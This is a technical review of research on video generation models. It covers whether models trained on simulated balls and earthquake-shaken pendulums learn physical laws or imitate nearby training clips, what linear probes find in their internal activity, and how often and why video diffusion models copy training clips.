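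For collisions, the researchers plotted each training clip as a point on a plane, with one ball's initial speed on each axis. They then removed the clips in one or more square regions. The models did well in holes surrounded by training clips, with errors close to those on speeds in the training data. They did badly outside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points.

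Being inside the hull of the training data does not guarantee success, and the distance to the nearest examples matters as well. In the uniform-motion test, a speed of 2.5 is inside the hull of a training set that covers 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, yet the model failed there. It likely did better in the collision test because only a combination of speeds was missing. When a hole in the training data is completely surrounded, each ball's speed still appears in the training clips, paired with different speeds of the other ball. The uniform-motion training set leaves out the tested speed entirely.

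Kang and colleagues trained two models on clips of balls moving at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0. In one training set, every ball moved from left to right. In the other, the researchers mirrored some clips so that balls moved both ways. They tested both models on balls moving to the right at lower speeds, from 1.0 to 2.5. The first model made the balls too fast. The second sometimes reversed them immediately after the opening frames. Balls never turned round in the training clips, so the model had broken a rule that held in all of them. Kang and colleagues infer that it treated a mirrored clip as the closest match.

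But a mirrored clip is not the closest match in velocity. A ball moving right at 1.0 differs by 1.5 from one moving right at 2.5, but by 3.5 from one moving left at 2.5. A model that copied the nearest velocity would never reverse the ball. Perhaps the model matches clips by the ball's position in the opening frames. At a speed of 1.0, a ball moves less than three pixels across those frames, so clips of balls moving in either direction might be plausible matches.

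This also affects the main experiment, because all the training used flipping unless the paper specifies otherwise. Some slow balls in the out-of-distribution tests may have reversed too. A ball that should move right at 0.5 but moves left at 1.0 adds an error of 1.5, three times as much as one that speeds up to 1.0 but still moves right. The share of the average error that comes from such reversals is unknown.

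### Which features the models keep

Kang and colleagues set pairs of features against each other to find out which ones determine the training examples a model treats as similar and imitates. In one test, they trained the model on clips containing only red balls and blue squares, then gave it opening frames that showed a red square. The model could match it to the balls by colour or to the squares by shape. It kept the colour and turned the square into a ball.

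| Features in conflict | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 tests |
| Size and shape | Kept the size and changed the shape |
| Speed and shape | Kept the speed and changed the shape |
| Colour and size | Kept the colour; changed the size in all 202 tests with two extreme sizes, but only slightly when sizes varied continuously |
| Colour and speed | Kept the colour and changed the speed considerably |
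| Size and speed | Usually kept both when they varied continuously, with a slight preference for size at the extremes |

From these contests, Kang and colleagues rank the features in the order colour, size, speed, shape. When all the balls were red, so colour no longer conflicted with size or speed, the changes disappeared. The order stayed the same when the researchers retrained the models with the encoder from CogVideo, a released video generator. The researchers suggest that the low rank of shape may explain why video generators often fail to keep an object's shape consistent.

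The researchers explain the order by how much each change alters the image. Changing a ball's colour alters nearly every pixel inside it, while changing a ball into a square alters mainly the corners. If the model drifts towards a familiar example by changing as few pixels as possible, it will change the shape first. To check this, the researchers trained a model on blue balls and red rings, because turning a ring into a ball means filling in its centre. This model sometimes changed the colour instead of the shape. The ranking therefore depends on how much of the picture each feature occupies and is not a fixed property of video models, so a large object that changes shape might give a different order.

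The contests were also ambiguous by design. If every red object in training is a ball, the data fit equally well with the rule that red objects are balls and the rule that objects keep their shape. A person would trust the second rule, but the model relied on the first. That is a real weakness in a simulator, though nothing in the training data contradicted the first rule. Results can be much better when the training data break the link between features. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (2025) describes an image model trained on circles that varied in colour, size and background. The training data included only four of the eight possible combinations: a starting combination and three others that each changed one feature. The model then drew the other four correctly.

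### How far the evidence supports "case-based"

Kang and colleagues conclude that their models imitate the closest training example instead of learning general rules. On the project page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, they make the stronger claim that video generation "fails to learn physical laws from video data, even with scaling". The reversing balls and the squares that turn into balls would be hard to explain if the models had learned that objects keep their speed and shape. These two results are better evidence for case-based generalisation than the large errors outside the training range, which many kinds of model would make.

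The models interpolate accurately between training speeds and appear to retain part of an unfamiliar speed. A smooth function fitted to the training range would do both, and would also drift back towards familiar values outside that range. The evidence therefore does not show that the models store and retrieve individual clips. The removal test used on arithmetic would help to distinguish a smooth fit from literal retrieval.

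Missing information probably didn't cause the failures. When the researchers gave a collision model the balls' initial state in numbers as well as frames, its errors outside the training range rose slightly, and a written description of the same facts raised them much more.

The models had at most 456 million parameters, and an ability may appear only at a larger size, as pushing did in Meta's robot models. But in uniform motion, the largest models' error at speeds in the training range was already close to the lowest possible. A bigger model trained on the same clips would have little left to learn from them, and the training would not obviously favour a rule that also holds at a speed of 6, outside that range. More varied data or pretraining seems more promising here than a bigger model.

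Extrapolation is also a demanding test. Every training clip fits the rule that a ball always keeps its speed, but also the rule that it does so only at speeds up to 4. What a network does outside the range of its training data depends on its design as well as on the data. In the image tests of Sethi and colleagues, a model that received the requested size through a simple linear layer drew 52 per cent of the out-of-range circles correctly, compared with 7 and 10 per cent for two standard alternatives. A much larger model scored 45 per cent, no better than the small one.

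The frozen encoder may have made extrapolation harder, even though it preserved the balls' speeds. Sethi and colleagues compared models trained directly on pixels with models trained on the output of a pretrained encoder. Outside the training range, the pixel models drew 52 per cent of sizes and 30 per cent of positions correctly, while the encoder-based models drew 7 per cent of sizes and no positions correctly. Part of the difference arose because the pretrained encoder produced only 16 tokens per image. Raising that to 64 increased the encoder-based models' score for size to 36 per cent.

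### A repeat of the test, and models with built-in rules

The basic result has held up in new runs. In *Learning How the World Evolves*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained the smallest ByteDance model using the same simulator and added two kinds of motion: a ball that loses energy as it bounces, and one that grows or shrinks as it travels. They measured errors in position instead of speed. Averaged over the five motions, the error was 0.069 inside the training range and 0.369 outside it. The replication is partial because they used one seed and a tenth to a fifth as many training steps.

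Li and colleagues then built a model that extrapolates far better. It describes each frame by the positions and widths of its visual features, and takes differences between the three opening frames to get an initial speed and acceleration. From there it repeats three updates:

acceleration ← acceleration + f

speed ← speed + acceleration

position ← position + speed

A trained network supplies only the correction f, and the rest is fixed arithmetic. With 4.1 million parameters, the model had an average error of 0.044 inside the training range and 0.057 outside it. That gap is about 24 times smaller than the diffusion model's. The gap was only five times smaller when one model was trained on all five motions at 128 by 128 pixels, half the width and height of the clips in the main comparison.

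The model's design supplies much of the physics, although Li and colleagues describe the result as extrapolating learned dynamics. If f is zero, a rolling ball keeps its speed and a falling ball keeps its acceleration, whatever their values. The network has to contribute more when balls bounce or collide, and the gaps were larger in those cases, at 0.018 and 0.027, compared with 0.003 for uniform motion. These are still far below the diffusion model's gaps of 0.179 and 0.134, so the built-in arithmetic also seems to help with motion that it does not fully determine.

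Their ablations help separate the causes. When they replaced the three updates with direct prediction of the next frame's features, the average gap rose from 0.013 to 0.168. When they kept the updates but switched to the frozen encoder from the ByteDance experiments, it rose to 0.090. That is still less than a third of the diffusion model's 0.300, so the encoder can't be the main reason the original models failed.

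Tang and colleagues supplied even more of the physics. In their system, ProgGen, a large language model writes programs that find the objects, move them and draw the new frames. Ten clips are enough to fit the remaining constants. For uniform motion outside the training range, the error is 0.015 in their main results and 0.018 in their appendix, with the same number of clips. Both figures are close to the floor. But the language model had already learned physics from text, and ProgGen's simulator appears to be Box2D, the engine that produced the test clips. *Render, Don't Decode* (2026) presents another design that follows balls with unfamiliar sizes and speeds, but the evidence is four example sequences.

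### What pretraining might change

These experiments don't show whether a model trained on millions of ordinary videos would do better. Kang and colleagues trained from scratch because nobody outside a company knows what data its pretrained models were trained on. As a check, in the version presented at the ICML conference in 2025, they fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, a released model trained on internet video, on uniform motion for 300,000 steps. Its error was 0.051 inside the range and 0.908 outside it, compared with 0.014 and 0.358 for their own 89.5-million-parameter model. They conclude that pretraining does not solve the problem. But even at familiar speeds, the fine-tuned model's error was nearly four times that of the model trained from scratch, so it is a poor test of what pretraining can add.

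Other work suggests that pretrained models contain more physical information than their videos show. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three released video generators backwards, from a finished clip towards noise, and recorded their internal activity. Using Kang and colleagues' parabola clips, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a ball's starting position and speed from this activity. It accounted for at least 99 per cent of the variation in position and between 88 and nearly 100 per cent of the variation in speed. The same method distinguished physically possible videos from impossible ones with 81 per cent accuracy for the best model, but did no better than chance using the encoder's output alone.

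These results make a bad video weaker evidence that a model lacks physical knowledge, but they do not show that the models have learned a law. The generators had the whole clip to work from, and measuring a ball's speed is easier than continuing its motion correctly. Esmati and colleagues caution that information a linear formula can extract is not necessarily a representation of physical laws.

Making a pretrained model larger does not reliably correct its motion either. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) reports that the 14-billion-parameter versions of two released generators, Wan and Cosmos, showed slower motion than their versions with 5 and 2 billion parameters respectively. Yet training a small add-on to Wan with 100 examples partly corrected how objects fell, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of scene. A narrow set of examples may therefore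 teach a pretrained model more than one trained from scratch. *PhysWeep* (2026) tests released generators for the case-based behaviour that Kang and colleagues described. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports that a pretrained model, fine-tuned only on rendered lamps, could make a lamp in a real photograph swing with the timing that the equation of motion predicts.

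## Shaken pendulums: a physical law learned from video alone

The lamp in that photograph comes from *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (November 2026), probably the strongest published case for rule learning in a video model. Researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology took six released image-to-video models and trained them further on simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. They used the ordinary flow-matching loss, with no term that encoded a law of motion or penalised a model for breaking one.

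### A lamp in an earthquake

Each clip lasts 12 seconds and shows one lamp from the side against a black background. The ceiling moves sideways, following recorded earthquakes that the team had passed through computer models of buildings. The 5,206 training clips cover 91 earthquake records, 15 buildings, eight lamp shapes and five pendulum lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres. The lamp always starts at rest, and its true motion obeys

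θ″ + 2ζω·θ′ + ω²·sin θ = −(u″/L)·cos θ

Here θ is the lamp's angle from the vertical, u is the position of the ceiling, L is the effective length of the pendulum, and each prime marks a rate of change over time. The natural frequency ω comes from ω² = g/L, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so longer pendulums swing more slowly. The damping ratio ζ is 0.005, so a swing takes about a minute to die down.

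The models received the first frame, a video of the moving ceiling with the lamp hidden, the ceiling's position sampled 120 times a second, and two numbers for the pendulum's length. From these inputs, they had to predict how the lamp would respond to the ceiling's motion. They generated two seconds at a time, and each new window started from the last two seconds of the model's own output.

The team froze the original weights and trained only small add-on matrices and new input layers. Before this training, none of the six models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases, and most couldn't keep the lamp's shape. After it, the average sideways error on 400 unseen cases was 18.7 millimetres for Wan, less than one pixel. It was 22 to 26 millimetres for Hunyuan, Helios, Cosmos and Kandinsky, and 62 millimetres for SANA.

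Each group of unseen cases changed one factor: the earthquake, the building, the pendulum's length (0.70 to 1.76 metres in these cases), or the object (a birdcage or plant basket instead of a lamp). Wan's median error stayed below half the size of the swing in all 13 unseen conditions.

To check that the models were responding to the shaking, the team halved, switched or stopped the ceiling's motion after six seconds in 24 unseen cases, producing 63 edited versions. The video before each edit stayed the same, so a model replaying a remembered clip would have produced the same motion as without the edit. The team counted an edit as followed if the lamp's motion changed in the right direction and the error in that change was less than half the size of the true change. Wan followed 60 of the 63 edits, the next four models followed between 53 and 63, and SANA followed 27.

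### Three tiers of the same law

A small average error doesn't prove that a model has learned the law, because most swings in an earthquake are small, and a much simpler equation works almost as well for those. The Harbin team therefore tested three consequences of the law, each of which needs a more exact version of it.

The first is resonance. At small angles sin θ is nearly equal to θ, and the lamp's movement relative to the ceiling's depends only on how fast the ceiling shakes:

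H(Ω) = 1 + (D/L)·Ω²/(1 − Ω² + 2iζΩ)

Ω is the shaking frequency divided by the lamp's natural frequency, D is the distance from the pivot to the tracked point on the lamp, and i is the square root of −1. When the ceiling moves slowly, the lamp moves with it. The swing builds up near resonance (Ω = 1), and the lamp hardly moves when the shaking is much faster. All six models reproduced this pattern, and their responses at resonance differed from the true value by between 0.1 and 6 per cent.

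The second consequence is the arc. A rigid rod keeps the lamp on a circle, so a sideways displacement x must lift it by

z = D − √(D² − x²) ≈ x²/(2D)

The ceiling moves only horizontally, so no input specifies the lamp's rise. Five models kept the lamp closer to the arc than to a path that never rises, but SANA did not.

The third is that wide swings take longer. Gravity pulls the lamp back in proportion to sin θ, which grows more slowly than θ. The period is therefore

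T(θ₀) = T₀·(1 + θ₀²/16 + …)

where θ₀ is the largest angle of the swing, in radians, and T₀ is the period of a very small swing. From 10 to 60 degrees the period lengthens by 7.1 per cent. Under the simpler equation it wouldn't change at all.

| Tier | What the model must reproduce | Size in training, as a share of the swing's squared displacement | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resonance | 100% (the swing itself) | 6 of 6 |
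| 2 | The arc of a rigid rod | 5.8% | 5 of 6 |
| 3 | A period that lengthens with amplitude | 0.74% | 5 of 6, after two seconds of history |

To test the third tier, the team showed each model two seconds of a true swing and then had it continue the motion without shaking. At 45 and 60 degrees, the five successful models' median results were between 60 and 132 per cent of the true lengthening of the period. The standard was lenient, since a model passed if its median was closer to the truth than to a constant period. But the models were not just copying the period they had seen, because the reproduced share fell by only 2 to 20 percentage points when the team replaced the opening two seconds with a swing whose period did not depend on amplitude.

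A model that assumed a constant period would still match nearly all the motion in the training clips, and its loss would be barely higher. The model learned the effect even though it changed the motion by less than 1 per cent, which makes the result informative about the worry that appearance outweighs physics in the training loss. The setup was unusually favourable, though. The clips had a black background, and the loss gave 70 per cent of its weight to the foreground, so motion counted for much more than it does in web video.

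The 0.74 per cent is also an average, and most of the effect comes from the 1 per cent of training windows in which the lamp swings beyond 45 degrees. If every clip supplies six windows, there are about 300 of these, and the effect in them isn't tiny. Two smaller models that the team trained from scratch on the same clips also passed the test. The third tier is therefore good evidence that a video model can learn a subtle regularity from rare examples, but passing it doesn't require the model to go far beyond those examples.

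### Beyond the training clips

The pendulum's length gives a better test of that. The team fitted the equation of motion to each generated swing to find the corresponding length. For pendulums of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, a model that imitated the nearest training case would have generated swings matching lengths of 0.81 and 1.51 metres, an error of 14 to 17 per cent. Wan's median error was at most 6.3 per cent. The swings generated by Wan, Hunyuan and Helios always matched a length outside the training range, on the correct side.

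The models took this length from the picture, though they also received it as a number. When the team supplied a wrong number that would have changed the period by 17 per cent if Wan had relied on it, the period in Wan's videos changed by only 0.31 per cent. In scenes with two or three objects of different lengths, each object swung at its own period, although every training clip showed only one lamp.

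The two models trained from scratch failed here. One was a small version of Wan with as many trainable parameters as the add-ons to the full model, and the other was a simpler predictor without the random sampling of a diffusion model. Both had about half of Wan's error on ordinary validation cases. But when the pendulum's length was outside the training range, their swings matched it in only 14 to 18 of 36 cases, while Wan's matched it in all 36. They also merged three hanging objects into one in the centre, where the lamp had been in every training clip. Choosing between these models by validation error would have favoured the ones that generalised worse.

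Four of the pretrained models were also biased towards the centre. When the team moved the support 750 millimetres to one side, these models shifted it back towards the middle by a median of 75 to 288 millimetres, while Wan and Kandinsky followed it. Hunyuan stopped doing this once the team fed it the ceiling video through an input already in its original design.

### Law, state and propagation

To predict the lamp's motion correctly, a model needs both the right law and the lamp's present state, meaning its position and velocity, and it must update that state accurately over time. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes estimating a state from predicting the next one. It points out that most video generators keep no separate record of the state, so the past frames have to serve as one.

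The Harbin team gave the models a single frame of the lamp at the moment of release, with no earlier motion and no shaking. From 10 and 20 degrees, close to the pose in which every training clip begins, all six models made the lamp swing almost every time. From 45 and 60 degrees, most models failed. Hunyuan and Helios left the lamp motionless in mid-air in every release from 60 degrees, while other models made the swing too small or gave it the wrong period. Only Wan reproduced the longer period of a wide swing, in three of four random seeds. When the team instead gave Hunyuan two seconds of a physically correct swing ending in the same pose, its lamp swung at once, and the period lengthened with amplitude as it should.

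The team concludes from this that a model may produce a wrong video because it has the wrong state, even if it has learned the law. That is partly right, since a model that fails from one frame and succeeds from 48 must have learned something about how pendulums move. But the failures could also come from imitating the training clips. A single frame shows the lamp's angle, and the lamp started at rest in every training clip that began from a single frame, so the models had enough information to determine the state. In those clips the lamp also stayed still until the ceiling moved, so a model that imitated them would leave a tilted lamp hanging in the air. ByteDance's models similarly turned a red square into a ball because every red object in training had been a ball. If so, Hunyuan has learned the law for 48-frame inputs but a shortcut for single frames.

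Wan's result is harder to explain as memorisation. No training clip began with a tilted lamp, yet Wan's lamp fell and swung back, and the swing died away at a damping ratio of 0.0053. The true value is 0.005, which appears in none of the inputs. In the same test, the lamps generated by Kandinsky, Helios and SANA mostly swung wider over time, which can't happen without a push.

Mistakes carried over from earlier windows were a separate source of error. When the team replaced each model's own history with the true frames, 61 to 76 per cent of the sideways error after the first window disappeared. When they froze the true history at its last frame, so that it showed a position but no motion, errors rose about tenfold. The models evidently infer velocity from past frames, and small timing errors pass from one window to the next. Training had used only true histories, so the models had not been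 trained to recover from their own mistakes. Meta's robot models had a similar weakness until researchers trained them on longer rollouts.

### Two pendulums and a rocking block

The team then trained one version of Wan on three systems at once: the lamp, a double pendulum with one rod hanging from another, and a block that rocks on its edges when the floor shakes. The double pendulum swings in two patterns, a slow one and a fast one. In Wan's videos, both rods stayed on their arcs and both resonances appeared at nearly the right frequencies. However, when Wan was given only a single starting frame, the fast pattern died out within about two seconds. When it was given two seconds of preceding video, the fast pattern continued, and its period lengthened at 45 degrees.

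The block was harder for Wan to model. Wan got the moment of lift-off right, and the block rocked more slowly when it tilted further. But a real block suddenly loses speed each time it hits the floor, and in Wan's videos this drop was only 31 per cent of its true size. Neither using more denoising steps nor giving the model true histories raised it to half. The drop was preserved when the team passed the simulator's own clips through the encoder, so the encoder wasn't the cause. They suggest that an impact gives the model little to learn from because it is over in an instant, while the lengthening period affects every cycle of a swing. ByteDance's models predicted collisions accurately inside their training range, so diffusion models can learn impacts when enough of the training data shows them.

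When the team removed some of the add-ons after training, the model became less accurate but still followed the law. It passed all three tiers, though the lamp's error grew 4.5 times, mostly because the model now got the pendulum's length wrong.

### Why these results differ from the ball experiments

Three differences in design probably explain much of why the pendulum models coped outside their training range when ByteDance's ball models did not.

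The test pendulums were close to the training data. A pendulum's period grows with the square root of its length, so the longest and shortest had periods only about 7 or 8 per cent outside the training range, whereas the fastest balls were 50 per cent faster than any in training. The image models of Sethi and colleagues also drew circles accurately only up to about a fifth beyond their largest training size. The Harbin team did not train only on small swings and then test wide ones, or test a pendulum three times as long as any in training. Its results therefore don't rule out that its models would also drift back towards familiar cases further outside the training range.

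The comparison with models trained from scratch suggests that pretraining helped, even at this short distance. It can't be the whole explanation, because Stable Video Diffusion extrapolated badly after Kang and colleagues fine-tuned it on balls. They trained it for 300,000 steps, whereas the Harbin team made 37,248 updates and left the original weights unchanged. These differences may have preserved more of what the Harbin team's models had learned from ordinary video, though neither team tested this. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that fine-tuning released models on simulated clips lowers errors on kinds of interaction left out of the fine-tuning.

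The third difference is that the ball models were given only three opening frames, while the pendulum models were given up to 48 frames of history and a full record of the shaking. This extra information alone probably doesn't explain the pendulum models' success, since numerical inputs didn't help the ball models, and Wan made no use of the numbers it was given for length. Variety in the data may matter more, because an earthquake drives a lamp through many combinations of angle and speed within a single clip, which leaves fewer shortcuts that fit all the data.

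These results don't measure the effect of scale. The Harbin team didn't vary model size within one family or the number of training clips, and its six models differ in design, encoder and pretraining. The small Wan trained from scratch doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because it also lacked pretraining. SANA's weakness probably has more to do with time resolution than with scale. It compresses eight frames of video into one step, while the others compress four, and even with true histories its error per window was about two and a half times Wan's.

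### Looking for physics inside the models

In the pendulum tests, researchers infer a law from a model's output. Others study its internal activity with probes, which are simple formulas like the linear one that Esmati and colleagues fitted to video generators. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of three released generators on simulated clips, 200 each of rolling balls, collisions and thrown balls. The researchers added noise to the clips and recorded the generators' activity as the generators removed it. Linear probes recovered speed, direction, momentum and gravity from this activity. At a single moment of the compressed clip, the activity accounted for 41 to 81 per cent of the variation in gravity, while the encoder's output accounted for 7 to 12 per cent. Activity in a small region around the object, 1 to 2 per cent of the tokens,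 was more informative than the average over the whole picture.

The probes also worked in altered scenes, such as those with a soda can instead of a ball, a new background, another camera angle or more balls. After Kneifl and colleagues adjusted only each probe's scale and offset on ten clips from the new scene, the probes still explained a median of 88 per cent of the variation in Wan and 91 per cent in CogVideoX, but only 30 per cent in Open-Sora. The researchers could also make balls that would have rolled left roll right, by shifting the model's activity along the direction the probe had found. This worked better than prompting, which succeeded in 30 per cent of cases at best. They did not manage to control other quantities this way, and they caution that their probes read physical states but don't show whether the model has learned the law that connects them.

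*Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models* (Zhan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) extended such readings to how bouncy a ball is, how thick a liquid is and how much friction slows a sliding object. A frozen video generator did about as well as V-JEPA 2, but both did worse than a method that measured the motion directly.

Kneifl and colleagues, like Esmati and colleagues, conclude that the generator constructs this information, because linear probes find so little of it in the input. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, shows that this doesn't follow. A model computes its activity from the compressed clip, the prompt and random noise, so the activity can't contain more information about the clip's physics than the clip and prompt do. The information may be in the input in a form that a linear probe can't read.

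Ghorbani demonstrated this on Wan 2.1's encoder, whose output had seemed to carry no sign of whether a video was physically possible. A linear probe fitted to the size of the change between frames in each part of the picture picked out the possible video in 78 per cent of pairs. It scored 62 per cent when judging videos one at a time, and the generator's internal activity may well give better results than that. So the transformer seems to make physical information easier to use, but low scores on the encoder's output don't prove that the transformer created that information.

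Esmati and colleagues had also suggested that generators encode more physics than their output shows. Ghorbani looked for the same thing in models that generate human movement as moving skeletons, and mostly did not find it. The models' internal activity gave almost no information about balance, or about whether a body was off the ground, beyond what a careful reading of the half-finished output gave. Early in denoising, it did give more information about how fast a jumping body would fall, but later the output gave as much.

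A model may not use physical quantities as a physics engine would, even when they are easy to read from its internal activity. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE, which encode videos but don't generate them. Both the direction of motion and the difference between possible and impossible events became readable about a third of the way through the network. A physics engine would use the direction of motion to work out whether an event is possible. These encoders represented the two in almost unrelated parts of their activity, which suggests that they solve the two tasks separately. Joseph and colleagues warn that diffusion models may be organised differently.

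Probing has not shown that larger models represent physics more clearly. In the comparison by Esmati and colleagues, probes predicted whether a video was physically possible most accurately from the smallest of three generators, which had 1.3 billion parameters, though the three also differed in design. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compared a generator with two families of encoders and found that the choice of benchmark and probe mattered much more than model size.

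## When video models copy their training clips

A video model copies when it generates a video that matches a particular training clip, or part of one, nearly exactly. This is a more literal failure than the case-based generalisation of the ball and pendulum models. When ByteDance's model turned a red square into a ball, for example, it was imitating familiar clips, but no training clip showed a square becoming a ball.

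### How researchers detect copies

*Frame by Familiar Frame* (Rahman, Perera and Patel, 2024) adapts SSCD, a network for finding copied pictures, to video. SSCD turns each frame into a list of numbers that changes little when someone edits the picture. The paper joins the lists for all the frames in a clip and compares two clips by the cosine similarity of their joined lists, which is 1 for an exact copy. Flipped, cropped or rotated copies scored between 0.80 and 0.98, and unrelated clips scored about 0.1.

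A score for the whole clip can miss a video that copies only a few frames, or one that copies the picture but not the motion. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore measured content and motion separately in *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*. For content, they compared every generated frame with every training frame and kept the highest SSCD similarity, counting anything above 0.4 as a copy. For motion, they compared optical flow, which records how each pixel moves from one frame to the next, over three consecutive steps. They counted a similarity above 0.5 as copied motion, unless the shot was still or the camera was only panning. Both scores agreed well with people's labels for 1,000 generated videos.

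Some of these thresholds are loose. One matching frame is enough to count as copied content. The motion score compares the direction of each pixel's movement and ignores its speed, so a clip replayed at half speed could still match.

Similarity is also a poor sign of copying when the training clips are very similar to each other. Even a perfect physics simulator would produce videos almost identical to some clip in ByteDance's largest datasets. To address this problem in their image experiments, Bonnaire and colleagues counted an image as a copy only if the nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. This rule misses copies of an image that appears twice in the training set.

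### How often video models copy

Copying is common in models trained on little data. Rahman and colleagues examined four models trained on UCF-101, a small collection of human actions, and found average top similarities of 0.59 to 0.74. For three of the models, they had only the samples on the developers' websites, which may not be typical. In a controlled test, which is better evidence, they trained one type of model on random subsets of UCF-101, and the similarity fell from 0.95 with 100 clips to 0.83 with 1,000. An image model trained on 1,000 single frames could produce new pictures, so video seems to need more examples.

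Chen and colleagues tested whether larger text-to-video models copy training clips by prompting them with 500 captions from the most duplicated clips in WebVid-10M, a large public video collection. They also tested RaMViD, which generates clips without a prompt.

| Model | Training collection checked | Videos with copied content | Videos with copied motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | WebVid-10M | 18% | 33% |
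| LaVie | WebVid-10M | 20% | 25% |
| VideoCrafter1 | WebVid-10M | 4% | 19% |
| VideoCrafter2 | WebVid-10M | 4% | 23% |
| RaMViD | UCF-101 | 45% | 24% |

The first four rows are close to a worst case, because the researchers chose captions likely to trigger copying. But RaMViD's 45 per cent was measured on its ordinary output.

Starting from a trained image generator makes a video model copy its training clips less, but the model can then reproduce images the generator was trained on. In tests by Rahman and colleagues, a model trained from scratch on UCF-101 had a similarity score of 0.74, while pretrained versions fine-tuned on the same clips scored between 0.30 and 0.47. ModelScope is built on the image generator Stable Diffusion. When Chen and colleagues gave ModelScope prompts known to make Stable Diffusion copy, 15 per cent of its videos reproduced Stable Diffusion's training images.

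Measurements on newer models are less informative. In *VMDT*, Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 WebVid captions to seven models, including CogVideoX-5B, Luma and Pika. The average similarity to the training clips was only 0.22 to 0.25, and the researchers concluded that the models were not reproducing training data at the pixel level. But an average can hide rare copies, since ten exact copies among 1,000 videos would raise it by less than 0.01. VideoCrafter2 scored 0.25 in this test and sometimes generated watermarks from its training clips. Using a different method, Chen and colleagues had measured an average of 0.27 for the same model and found copied content in 4 per cent of its videos.

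Nobody outside the companies that built them can calculate a copy rate for many larger models, because the training data are secret. *VidLeaks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) left out CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo and Wan for this reason. It tried to detect whether a clip had been in a model's training set by captioning the clip, generating several videos from the caption, and checking how closely these matched the clip's key frames and how much they varied. With no other information, the method ranked a training clip above an outside clip 83 per cent of the time for AnimateDiff and 97 per cent for InstructVideo. Training clips therefore leave a detectable trace, though this is weaker than copying. *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (2026) traces generated motion to the training clips that most influenced it, whether or not the model copied them.

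Newer models can copy a clip if they are trained on it alone. *From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) describes training CogVideoX-2b on single clips of subjects such as breaking waves or a spinning top. The output first resembled the clip loosely and later reproduced it almost exactly.

The usual quality scores don't reveal copying. FVD compares groups of videos, so a set of copies can score very well. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, found a related problem with FID in image models. A model's FID was nearly the same whether measured against training images or held-out images, even as the model went from making new pictures to copying training images. The FVD gains in the driving and game studies therefore can't rule out copying.

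### Why a perfect diffusion model could only copy

It is surprising that diffusion models produce anything new, because the best possible solution to their training problem is to copy. If the only possible clean clips are the training clips x_i, the estimate with the lowest average squared error for a noisy clip x is a weighted average of them:

D(x) = Σ_i w_i·x_i

w_i = exp(−‖x − √ᾱ·x_i‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ)) / Σ_j exp(−‖x − √ᾱ·x_j‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ))

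Here ᾱ is the share of the original signal's variance that remains, and 1 − ᾱ is the variance of the noise. The weight w_i is the probability that x came from clip i.

When the noise is heavy, many clips have similar weights and the estimate is blurry. As the noise falls, the nearest clip comes to dominate the estimate. If the squared distances from x to the two nearest rescaled clips differ by 1, the nearer clip gets about 2.7 times the weight of the other at a noise variance of 0.5, and e^50 times, or about 5 × 10^21, at a variance of 0.01. Each denoising step moves x towards the nearest clip, which raises that clip's weight further, until x reaches it.

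So a model that minimised its training loss perfectly would generate only training clips. Real models produce new clips because they do not reach this minimum.

### Copying starts late in training

Bonnaire and colleagues explain the failure by the order in which a network learns. In their face-image models, trained on 128 to 32,768 pictures, copying started some time after overfitting, and larger collections delayed it in the same way. If τ_gen is when the images become good and τ_mem is when copies begin to appear, then for n training images and a network of width W, they found

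τ_gen ∝ 1/W

τ_mem ∝ n/W

A network of 4 million parameters began to produce good images after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. It began to copy those images after about 300 steps per image. With 1,000 training images, copying therefore began at about 300,000 steps, so for about 200,000 steps the model produced good, new images. Larger training sets lengthened this period.

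This happens because neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first. The perfect solution has a smooth part, which depends on what faces generally look like, and a jagged part, which pulls towards each training image. Bonnaire and colleagues derived the same two times mathematically for a simplified network.

*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) found that copying also starts later in proportion to dataset size in image models with about 0.5 billion parameters and in text diffusion models. After 262,144 training steps, 1 per cent of the generated images were copies when the model was trained on the largest dataset, and up to 100 per cent were copies with smaller datasets. The researchers also trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces. Given the same starting noise, the two models generated nearly identical faces until copying began, then each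 generated faces closer to those in its own training set. Before copying began, the models must have been learning something common to both sets.

### New pictures from old patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain the failure by the network's design. A convolutional network computes each pixel's estimate from a limited patch around it, and applies the same computation everywhere in the picture. Under these two restrictions, the best possible estimate for the pixel at position p is

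D(x)(p) = Σ_k w_k·c_k

where k runs over every patch in every training image, wherever it occurs, and c_k is the central pixel of patch k. The weights have the same form as before, but they compare only the patch of x around p with each training patch. Distant parts of the picture can therefore follow different training images, and the result is a mosaic.

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The unrestricted solution can generate only those two. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the restricted solution can generate any pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its patch. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the images.

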